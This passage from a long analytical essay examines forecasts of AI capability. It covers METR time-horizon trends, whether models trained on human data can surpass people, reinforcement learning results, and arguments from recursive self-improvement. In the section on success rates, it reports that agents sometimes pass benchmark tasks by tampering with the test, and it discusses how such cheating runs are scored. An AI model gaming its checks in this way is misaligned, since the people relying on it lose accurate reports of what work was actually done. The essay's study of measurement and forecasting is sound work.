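| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | January 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | November 2026 |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5. The 12-hour figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

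METR then introduced much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The figure for Astra is second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes it to The Information and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

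The older doubling times come from January, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists two of them, with 95 percent confidence intervals, as 196 days (162 to 223) over 2019–2025 and 131 days (107 to 161) since 2023. METR's figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days. The differences matter because they compound, and *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year with a seven-month doubling time and about ten with a doubling time of three and a half months.

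### From twelve hours to a working month

Suppose that a developer wants to know when an AI system will complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon must double

$$\log_2 \frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8$$

times. The answer then depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Days to a working month | Date reached | Horizon expected by September 2026 |
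|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 340 | January 2027 | 62 h |
| 131 days | About 500 | June 2027 | 36 h |
| 196 days | About 750 | February 2028 | 25 h |

This calculation combines three doubling times from before METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026 with a 12-hour starting point from after the correction. The mismatch probably makes little difference. Using a METR results file that runs to April, Poleg gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. These would shorten the longest wait in the table by about a month and the middle one by about a week.

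The starting point is a much larger source of error. According to Cotra, the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the wait would be about 650 days if the true value is 5.3 hours and about 175 days if it is 66 hours. If the doubling time could also be anywhere from 89 to 196 days, the wait could range from four months to two years and eight months.

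Astra offers a rough check, since a working week is about 40 hours, close to the 36 hours that the 131-day rate predicts. Extrapolating from Astra with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a working month in about April 2027. But METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so part of the increase may come from the new tasks. The choice of tasks can make a large difference. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, puts GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, six times METR's figure, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure. The growth rates differ much less, with WeirdML's doubling time at around five months.

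### How few long tasks there are

A measurement of month-long ability should use month-long tasks, and METR's January suite had none. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR (2026) acknowledged in March that none was over 30 hours. A month of work, at 167 hours, is more than five times as long as the longest task. Cotra adds that the completion times of long tasks are more often guesses.

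Small samples had already made results hard to interpret at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six. A model with a 30 percent chance of passing each one would fail them all about 12 percent of the time. The essay suggests that the developer may have held back the model's cybersecurity skills for safety reasons. It adds that training on such contests could raise a model's horizon without making it better at much else.

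Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. To have three people complete each of 30 month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for about 15,000 hours of skilled work, or seven and a half years for one person, and more if some attempts failed. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests cheaper methods, such as having AI judges rate difficulty, but many of these wouldn't measure difficulty in human hours. METR might then be able to tell that AI was speeding up research enormously, but not whether its horizon exceeded 200 hours.

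### Half the time or four times in five

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half of their month-long assignments. GPT-5's horizon fell by a factor of 5.5 when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. If the factor stayed at about five, a system with a 50% horizon of one month would have an 80% horizon of about 33 hours. Raising the 80% horizon to a month would take another 2.3 doublings, or about ten months at one doubling every 131 days.

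The 80% figure also depends heavily on the method. METR found that its curve is very sensitive to failures on the easiest tasks. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The cut to the 50% horizon is the smaller problem for a forecaster, since it delays the forecast by less than three months. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

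Agents also sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test. METR has people review suspicious runs and re-score them. At least three rules for scoring these runs are defensible. A run can count as a failure because the user didn't get the work. It can be discarded if the agent might have succeeded without cheating. Or it can count as a success, to show what the agent can achieve when the scoring permits cheating.

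The way cheating runs are counted can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose that in ten runs on 16-hour tasks, an agent succeeds without cheating in four, cheats in three and fails in three (invented figures). Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the cheating runs are excluded and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, the corresponding 50% horizons are about 10, 23 and 45 hours. At 131 days per doubling, going from the lowest to the highest would take more than nine months.

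### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer, which most jobs lack. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

OpenAI has published success rates for its own research tasks, whose lengths are also estimates of how long a human would take. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. One can use these rates in METR's formula by treating all tasks in a range as having the same length, the geometric mean of the range's endpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

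| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

With only two points per curve, this estimate is crude, especially for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the shortest tasks used. Still, it shows how two people can disagree about the same company's progress. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely moved because the agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach a working month in about May 2029, two years later than the estimate that starts from Astra's reported horizon.

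In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the 80% figures. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and at nine minutes for Google's. For the first estimate, he raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because the two sets of task lengths are based on different people's working speeds. METR's professionals start without any knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. At that upper limit, a ten-hour METR task would take an OpenAI researcher one hour, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold, which Naam rightly says is still a real gap. Following OpenAI's tasks over time may also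 be misleading, because researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder work.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work, so a single horizon for "AI research" would misdescribe all of them. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

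### Why several curves fit the same points

Every estimate so far assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but three curves can fit nearly the same measurements and then diverge. The table below shows an example with invented figures and a present horizon of 12 hours. One curve doubles every 4.3 months. In another, the next doubling takes three months, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The third levels off at 48 hours.

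| Time | Constant doubling | Accelerating | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| One year ago | 1.7 h | 1.3 h | 1.9 h |
| Now | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| In one year | 83 h | 350 h | 35 h |
| In two years | 570 h | 480,000 h | 46 h |

A year ago, the curves' highest and lowest values differed by less than a factor of 1.5. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, which is too wide to distinguish the curves at that point. Two years from now, the highest value is about 10,000 times the lowest.

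METR prefers a curve with a constant doubling time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, one type of accelerating curve. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons to use the constant rate as a default. But the comparison predates most of the models in METR's current debate, and later measurements suggest a faster rate since 2024. This could be the start of a continuing acceleration, or a one-time increase in the rate after developers started letting models compute for longer before answering.

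An accelerating curve has a strange mathematical property. If the next doubling takes $d$ months and each one takes 10 percent less time than the last, then infinitely many doublings take

$$d + 0.9d + 0.81d + \cdots = \frac{d}{0.1} = 10d$$

months. With $d = 3$, the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months. It does so whether the present horizon is 12 hours or 12 seconds, so the measured level of ability has no influence on the date. If each doubling takes only 5 percent less time than the last, the wait becomes 60 months. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on $d$ and the rate of acceleration, and the rate is very hard to measure when each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two.

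An infinite horizon means that the system's success rate never drops below 50 percent, however long the task. This could happen if AI systems learn to notice and repair their mistakes, as people do, since a long project may then be not much harder than a series of short ones. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* includes a version of this argument, which compares how quickly success falls with task length for models and for people. The argument's proponent believes that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with people in this respect, but admits that the trend is noisy and wasn't statistically significant across companies until that model arrived. Acceleration could also come from AI systems that help with AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved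 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 and attributes most of the change to AI.

A forecast of rapid growth is easy to misjudge because a large error in the level can be a small error in the date. The accelerating curve in the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post called it strong evidence against the curve, and no model seemed likely to reach four hours in time. Naam's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months early on METR's scale. Naam also finds that AI 2027 overestimates real-world horizons more than a hundredfold, which is about seven doublings. That corresponds to an error of two and a half years if horizons double every 131 days, and much longer if real work improves as slowly as he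 believes.

Arguments that growth in time horizons will level off usually start from its inputs, such as compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 46 percent of this growth came from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days. Time horizons would still grow exponentially, but more slowly, and would plateau only if progress in algorithms faded as well.

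*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead infers a plateau from the data. It models the basic ability and reasoning ability of AI systems separately and tries three shapes of growth. An S-shaped curve gave by far the smallest average squared error. The paper also reports a better fit than METR's exponential, but says this comparison isn't rigorous because its model has more adjustable parameters. Extra parameters usually improve the fit to the data used for fitting, so a fair test would fit each curve without the newest AI systems and compare how well the curves predict their results.

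Later measurements allow a similar comparison. The two forecasts nearly coincided until about July 2026, after which METR's kept rising and the S-shaped one flattened. The November update reported continued exponential growth, which is evidence against a plateau in 2026 but not against one in 2028, because an S-shaped curve with a higher ceiling could still fit the data. To make such a forecast testable, its proponents would have to specify the ceiling and a date by which growth must slow.

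Forecasters who simply extended the trend have recently been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and in March she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different measure, in which models must answer without written reasoning, and estimates that Astra had already reached 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had expected horizons above 7 minutes by 2028. Two examples can't establish how reliable the method is over several years. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has too few settled predictions for forecasters to calibrate their confidence.

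### What a month-long horizon would leave unproved

METR's measurements would not show that an AI system was better than the best people, even if it could complete month-long software tasks. METR defines the length of a task by how long skilled people took to complete it, so a problem that no person has solved has no length, and no point on the scale represents superhuman ability. A longer horizon shows that a system can do a larger piece of work that people can also do. The system might do this work faster and in thousands of copies, but a thousand competent programmers can't necessarily solve a problem that the best programmer can't.

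To conclude that the planned system will reach superhuman general intelligence, the developer must also assume that whatever makes a system succeed at long, checkable software tasks will make it surpass the best people at nearly all other intellectual work, including work that no program can score.

METR's own results give reasons to doubt that this will follow automatically. METR finds similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A field that lagged a thousandfold behind software and improved at the same rate would be ten doublings behind, or about three and a half years at 131 days per doubling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two findings about work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new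 AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

For a planning exercise in March, METR (2026) imagined AI systems with a horizon of about 200 hours, more than a working month. It assumed they would be "staggeringly good at verifiable tasks" but only decent at messy ones, and would write about as well as an entry-level METR employee who knew the context. These assumptions are expert judgement, and such systems may turn out better or worse. But the exercise shows that people who know the measure well can imagine systems with a month-long horizon that lack superhuman general intelligence.

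Sarma and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the milestone. They would revise any forecast that puts AGI far away once an AI system can complete software projects of several weeks. This is reasonable, because such a system would have overcome many of the obstacles that sceptics name. It would still be unclear how the system could then exceed the people whose work it learned from.

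## Checking the step from human data to better-than-human results

A language model begins by learning to predict what people write. If training succeeded perfectly, the model would give each possible next word the same probability that people give it. If 60 percent of the people who answer a medical question get it right, a perfect imitator would also get it right 60 percent of the time. A sceptic can therefore object that a system trained on human work can at best match the people who produced it.

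### The "no human ceiling" assumption

Google DeepMind takes the opposite view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out its plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The plan assumes that there is no "human ceiling", so AI will continue to improve at a task after it matches the most capable person. The paper supports this with three claims:

1. AI has already surpassed the best people at several tasks, including chess, Go, the quiz show Jeopardy! and predicting the shapes of proteins.
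2. AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should appear in more and more tasks.
3. There is no known principled reason why progress should stop at the human level.

The chess evidence is overwhelming. The best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. On the Elo scale, a lead of 761 points gives an expected score of

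$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-761/400}} \approx 98.8\%$$

The exact figure means little, because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents, but nobody doubts which is stronger.

However, the superhuman systems in the paper are specialists, and its general systems are mostly well below expert level. The best of the general systems, OpenAI's o1, ranked in the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming problems. The paper's prediction that the two kinds of progress will combine is an extrapolation. Its main support for the third claim is that the researchers looked for arguments that progress would stop and found none, which the paper calls "somewhat anecdotal".

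That is enough for a safety plan, because being unprepared for superhuman AI could be far worse than preparing for it unnecessarily. But a developer who promises a superhuman system also has to explain how a system that learned from people will surpass them, even if nothing prevents it from doing so. At least four mechanisms are possible, and they support very different conclusions.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

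In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky asks whether predicting all the text on the internet takes more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it has. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. To predict what follows "8,633", a model must find the factors, which is harder. If the primes have hundreds of digits, multiplying them is still easy, but factoring the product is as impractical as breaking the RSA cipher without its key.

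Scientists reporting an experiment write down what happened, but a model trained to predict their report has to predict the result from the description of the method. Human text therefore contains information about the world that its writers observed rather than worked out by thinking, and a model could in principle learn more from it than the writers knew.

But a task can leave room for superhuman performance without making everyone who attempts it superhuman. Weather forecasters, for example, work on a problem that no human has mastered, and this doesn't give them superhuman ability. When a text gives a large number followed by its factors, a model that can't factor the number can spread its probabilities over the possible digits, at the expense of a higher loss on that passage. Such passages are rare, so learning to factor would barely improve the model's average loss. Even a model with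 more knowledge than the people who wrote its training text might not show it, because a better predictor will continue a confused student's essay by imitating the confusion more convincingly.

### Averaging out the mistakes of many experts

A model can also surpass its teachers if they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when this is possible. Suppose that $k$ experts supply the training data equally, and that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A perfect imitator learns the average of the experts:

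$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Write $R(f)$ for the average reward that a way of answering earns on the test questions. A model $\hat{f}$ transcends its experts if

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The perfect imitator never meets this condition, which proves the sceptic's objection in this setting. Its reward is the average of the experts' rewards, and an average can't exceed the largest value.

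The result changes if the model doesn't sample answers in proportion to their probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the model choose its most probable answers more often. Near zero, it almost always gives the single most probable one, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a model transcends its experts at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable answer scores higher than the best expert.

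For example, suppose three chess players each understand a different type of position, and the three types are equally common. Every position has ten possible moves. Each player always finds the best move in the type they understand and chooses at random in the other two, so each player, and a model that imitates them perfectly, finds the best move 40 percent of the time. In every position, the imitator gives the best move a probability of 40 percent and each other move less than 7 percent. A model that always picks the most probable move therefore plays perfectly. If the players shared a mistaken belief about the best move in some position, that model would play the mistaken move.

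Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by training three small language models on records of online chess games, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at around 1500, but the 1500 model didn't surpass its players. This is probably because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who often blunders, while a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, which left less for a vote to correct.

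This refutes the claim that imitation can never produce better play than the examples, but it is poor support for superhuman AI because the method only removes errors that the experts don't share. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### Learning from results

A system can learn without human examples if it can try something and get feedback on whether it worked. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned from human games. Later versions became superhuman by playing only against themselves, and AlphaZero did the same in chess and shogi.

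AlphaZero starts with an untrained neural network. It uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network would alone. When a game ends, the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's move choices more closely and to predict results more accurately. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

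Such a system needs a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. In Go, the verifier is the rule for counting the score. Go is also convenient because a computer can simulate it exactly and play millions of games, using little compute per game. Because the program plays itself, its opponent is always equally strong. Even when both sides play at random, one of them wins, so the program can learn from the first game.

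David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that AI is entering an "era of experience". Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises their argument as saying that AI systems will move beyond human data and learn autonomously from their own interactions. VentureBeat fairly describes their paper as conceptual and forward-looking. AlphaZero shows that learning from experience can surpass people in a game. But an AI system learning to run a pharmaceutical business can't practise millions of times, and may wait years for the result of one decision.

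### Speed, copies and memory

A system could also outperform people without reasoning any better than they do. If it worked 50 times as fast as a person, it would finish a year's work in about a week. It could run as thousands of copies, none of which would need training, and keep more text available than anyone could read in a lifetime. These advantages help more when people are limited by time or knowledge than when a problem requires an idea that nobody has had.

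Copying becomes much more powerful when there is a verifier. Suppose that one attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success. If 500 copies make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

A proof checker could pick out the successful attempts automatically. Without one, somebody would have to find about five good answers among 500. If the chance of success is zero, running extra copies doesn't help.

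### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Developers now use trial and error to train language models in mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward $r$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common version of the method then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

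$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

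This raises the question of whether the training creates abilities or only makes the model use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

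| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | Over 99% |
| After training | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful if it gets only one attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before this training) overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. The base models also assigned high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could already produce those solutions.

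They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mainly help a model find solutions it could already reach, but suggested that longer training or better exploration might do more. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did expand the range of problems the model could solve.

### The replies

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, since a model that makes 1,024 attempts at a problem may reach the right number by bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and another AI model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

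The objection explains only part of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand. On one benchmark, the base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and $\beta$ the chance after incorrect reasoning. If $\alpha > \beta$, and a large group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, then correct reasoning has a positive advantage on average and incorrect reasoning a negative one. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.1$ and correct reasoning in a fifth of the attempts, the advantages are about 1.5 and −0.4. Under these conditions, training on answers alone makes correct reasoning more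 common. But the theorem only covers reasoning that already occurs in some attempts, so it doesn't show that training will produce a kind of reasoning that never occurs.

Prolonged reinforcement learning may go further. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it found strategies the base models missed even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from this method diminished after thousands of steps, and performance sometimes began to fall.

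The clearest explanation of the conflicting results comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew all of the models' training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. (The two Yues are different people.) Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones. The gains disappeared when the training problems were far too hard for the models.

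Other experiments suggest that models gain most by combining skills they already have. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from about 40 to 69 percent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles, including some whose solutions had unfamiliar structures.

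New strategies seem much harder to learn. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a different approach from the one the models had practised. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned to reason only forwards or only backwards stopped improving at about 60 and 50 percent on longer problems. A model that had learned both did better, because reinforcement learning taught it when to use each. But *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded, which it interprets as the discovery of new procedures.

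The most recent results are mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model solved only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But longer training also brought a modest real improvement in reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the paper's own method raised it by 9.8 points. That method identifies problems that the model can't solve, or can barely solve, in 256 attempts, then supplies a few worked solutions from a teacher. This helps bring a weak model up to the level of a strong one, but a system that has surpassed everyone would have no stronger teacher.

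AlphaZero could learn without a teacher because enough of its games against itself ended in a win for one side. A language model that fails every attempt at a problem has no such results to learn from. It may still improve gradually if learning to solve each problem lets it sometimes solve a slightly harder one. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing training problems that follow this progression. Nobody has shown that suitable problems exist at every level from a student's exercises to discoveries beyond the best mathematicians.

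The dispute also has limited bearing on a developer's forecast. If training raised a base model's chance of finding a proof from one in a billion attempts to one in ten, it would make little practical difference whether the ability was "new". Most of these experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones, which may not have the same limits.

### Mathematics in 2026

The leading models have become much better at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced problems run by Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best system scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

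These problems have known answers, so solving them doesn't by itself mean a system has surpassed the people who wrote them. It may still surpass any one of those people, since few mathematicians could work at this level in every field covered. Verifiers can also be wrong. Epoch's update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If experts make that many mistakes in a carefully prepared mathematics benchmark, answer keys in less exact fields are unlikely to be more reliable.

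New theorems are better evidence that a system can go beyond human examples. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof gives very strong assurance that the conclusion follows. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and important.

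If a manuscript passes those checks, the system has produced a proof that wasn't in its training data, so the objection that it can only reproduce human work fails for that result. Perhaps none of the best mathematicians had tried to find the proof, though, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't have. A fairer comparison would give the system and leading specialists the same unsolved problems, chosen in advance, and count every success and failure.

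### Where answers are hard to check

Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can grade an attempt even when no person knows the answer. Most intellectual work has no such verifier. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on verifiers a bottleneck in fields where the truth is ambiguous, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training that relies on them as "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks". *Escaping the Verifier* proposes learning from expert demonstrations instead, but that again raises the question of how the system will surpass the experts.

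One alternative is to train a system on human judges' ratings. This doesn't limit the system to the judges' own level of performance, because people can often recognise work they couldn't produce. A reader can prefer the better of two novels without being able to write either. But the judges have to notice the improvement. If a model's legal strategy is better than any lawyer's for reasons that no lawyer understands, training on lawyers' ratings may discourage it. The training may also teach the model to write strategies that merely sound good.

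When METR had models score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people, and a proof checker can't do that kind of work instead. AI judges could still cost less than human judges and eventually be more perceptive.

A developer can reply that reasoning learned in mathematics will carry over to other fields. The controlled experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue gives limited support to this claim. Models could apply what they had learned from story problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, to problems in another, such as teachers in a school, if at least 1 percent of their original training data came from the new setting. With 0.1 percent or less, the transfer failed. The problems also had the same logic in both settings, while problems in algebra and diplomacy do not.

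Some answers are hard to check now but easy to check later. After a system's initial training on text, researchers could train it further only on mathematics and programming, then ask it to predict the results of clinical trials, the effects of new policies and which research projects will succeed. They could give the best human forecasters the same information and later compare both sets of predictions with the outcomes. If the additional training repeatedly raised the system's accuracy from below the forecasters' to well above it, across fields the system hadn't practised, the developer would have direct evidence for the transfer that the argument depends on.

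## Checking an argument from self-improvement

Computers can check many of the answers in AI research. For example, a program can train a small model with a new method and measure whether its loss falls. A developer can therefore argue that AI systems will learn to do this research and build better successors, and that this recursive self-improvement will eventually produce superhuman general intelligence. The developer then only needs to know how to build a system that can work out how to design a superhuman one.

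### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In numbered steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
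4. Its successors could do the same, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Good begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone, so his argument can't show that anybody will build one. Step 4 also needs a premise about the size of each improvement. If successive machines scored 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 on some scale, and the gains kept halving, every machine would design a better one and none would reach 2.

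The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill both gaps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
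3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step in Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Even if the argument were sound, it would therefore give little support to a laboratory's forecast for 2028.

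A developer needs premise 2 to argue from human-level AGI to something better. Chalmers derives it from the claim that AI will come from an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Given that definition, the step from AI to AI+ is almost automatic, so the question becomes whether the method is extendible. Ordinary human reproduction isn't, because parents can't have more intelligent children by improving how they reproduce. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible.

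Current AI training combines both kinds of method. Training on human text resembles brain copying, while reinforcement learning can go further where there is a verifier. Scaling laws show that developers can also extend training by adding compute, but halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 100 times as much compute, so it is hard to say that training extends "easily" in this way. A developer can therefore defend Chalmers's premise well for mathematics and programming, but much less well for fields without a verifier.

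Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also considers a case where a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. No generation would then be more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Both sequences fit Good's reasoning, so we can only choose between them with evidence about the size of the gains.

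### CogPrime's route beyond human level

Goertzel claims that an advanced CogPrime system could radically improve itself, and he names two methods in support, supercompilation and automated theorem proving. He writes that he and his colleagues "intuitively suspect" the design could go well beyond human level.

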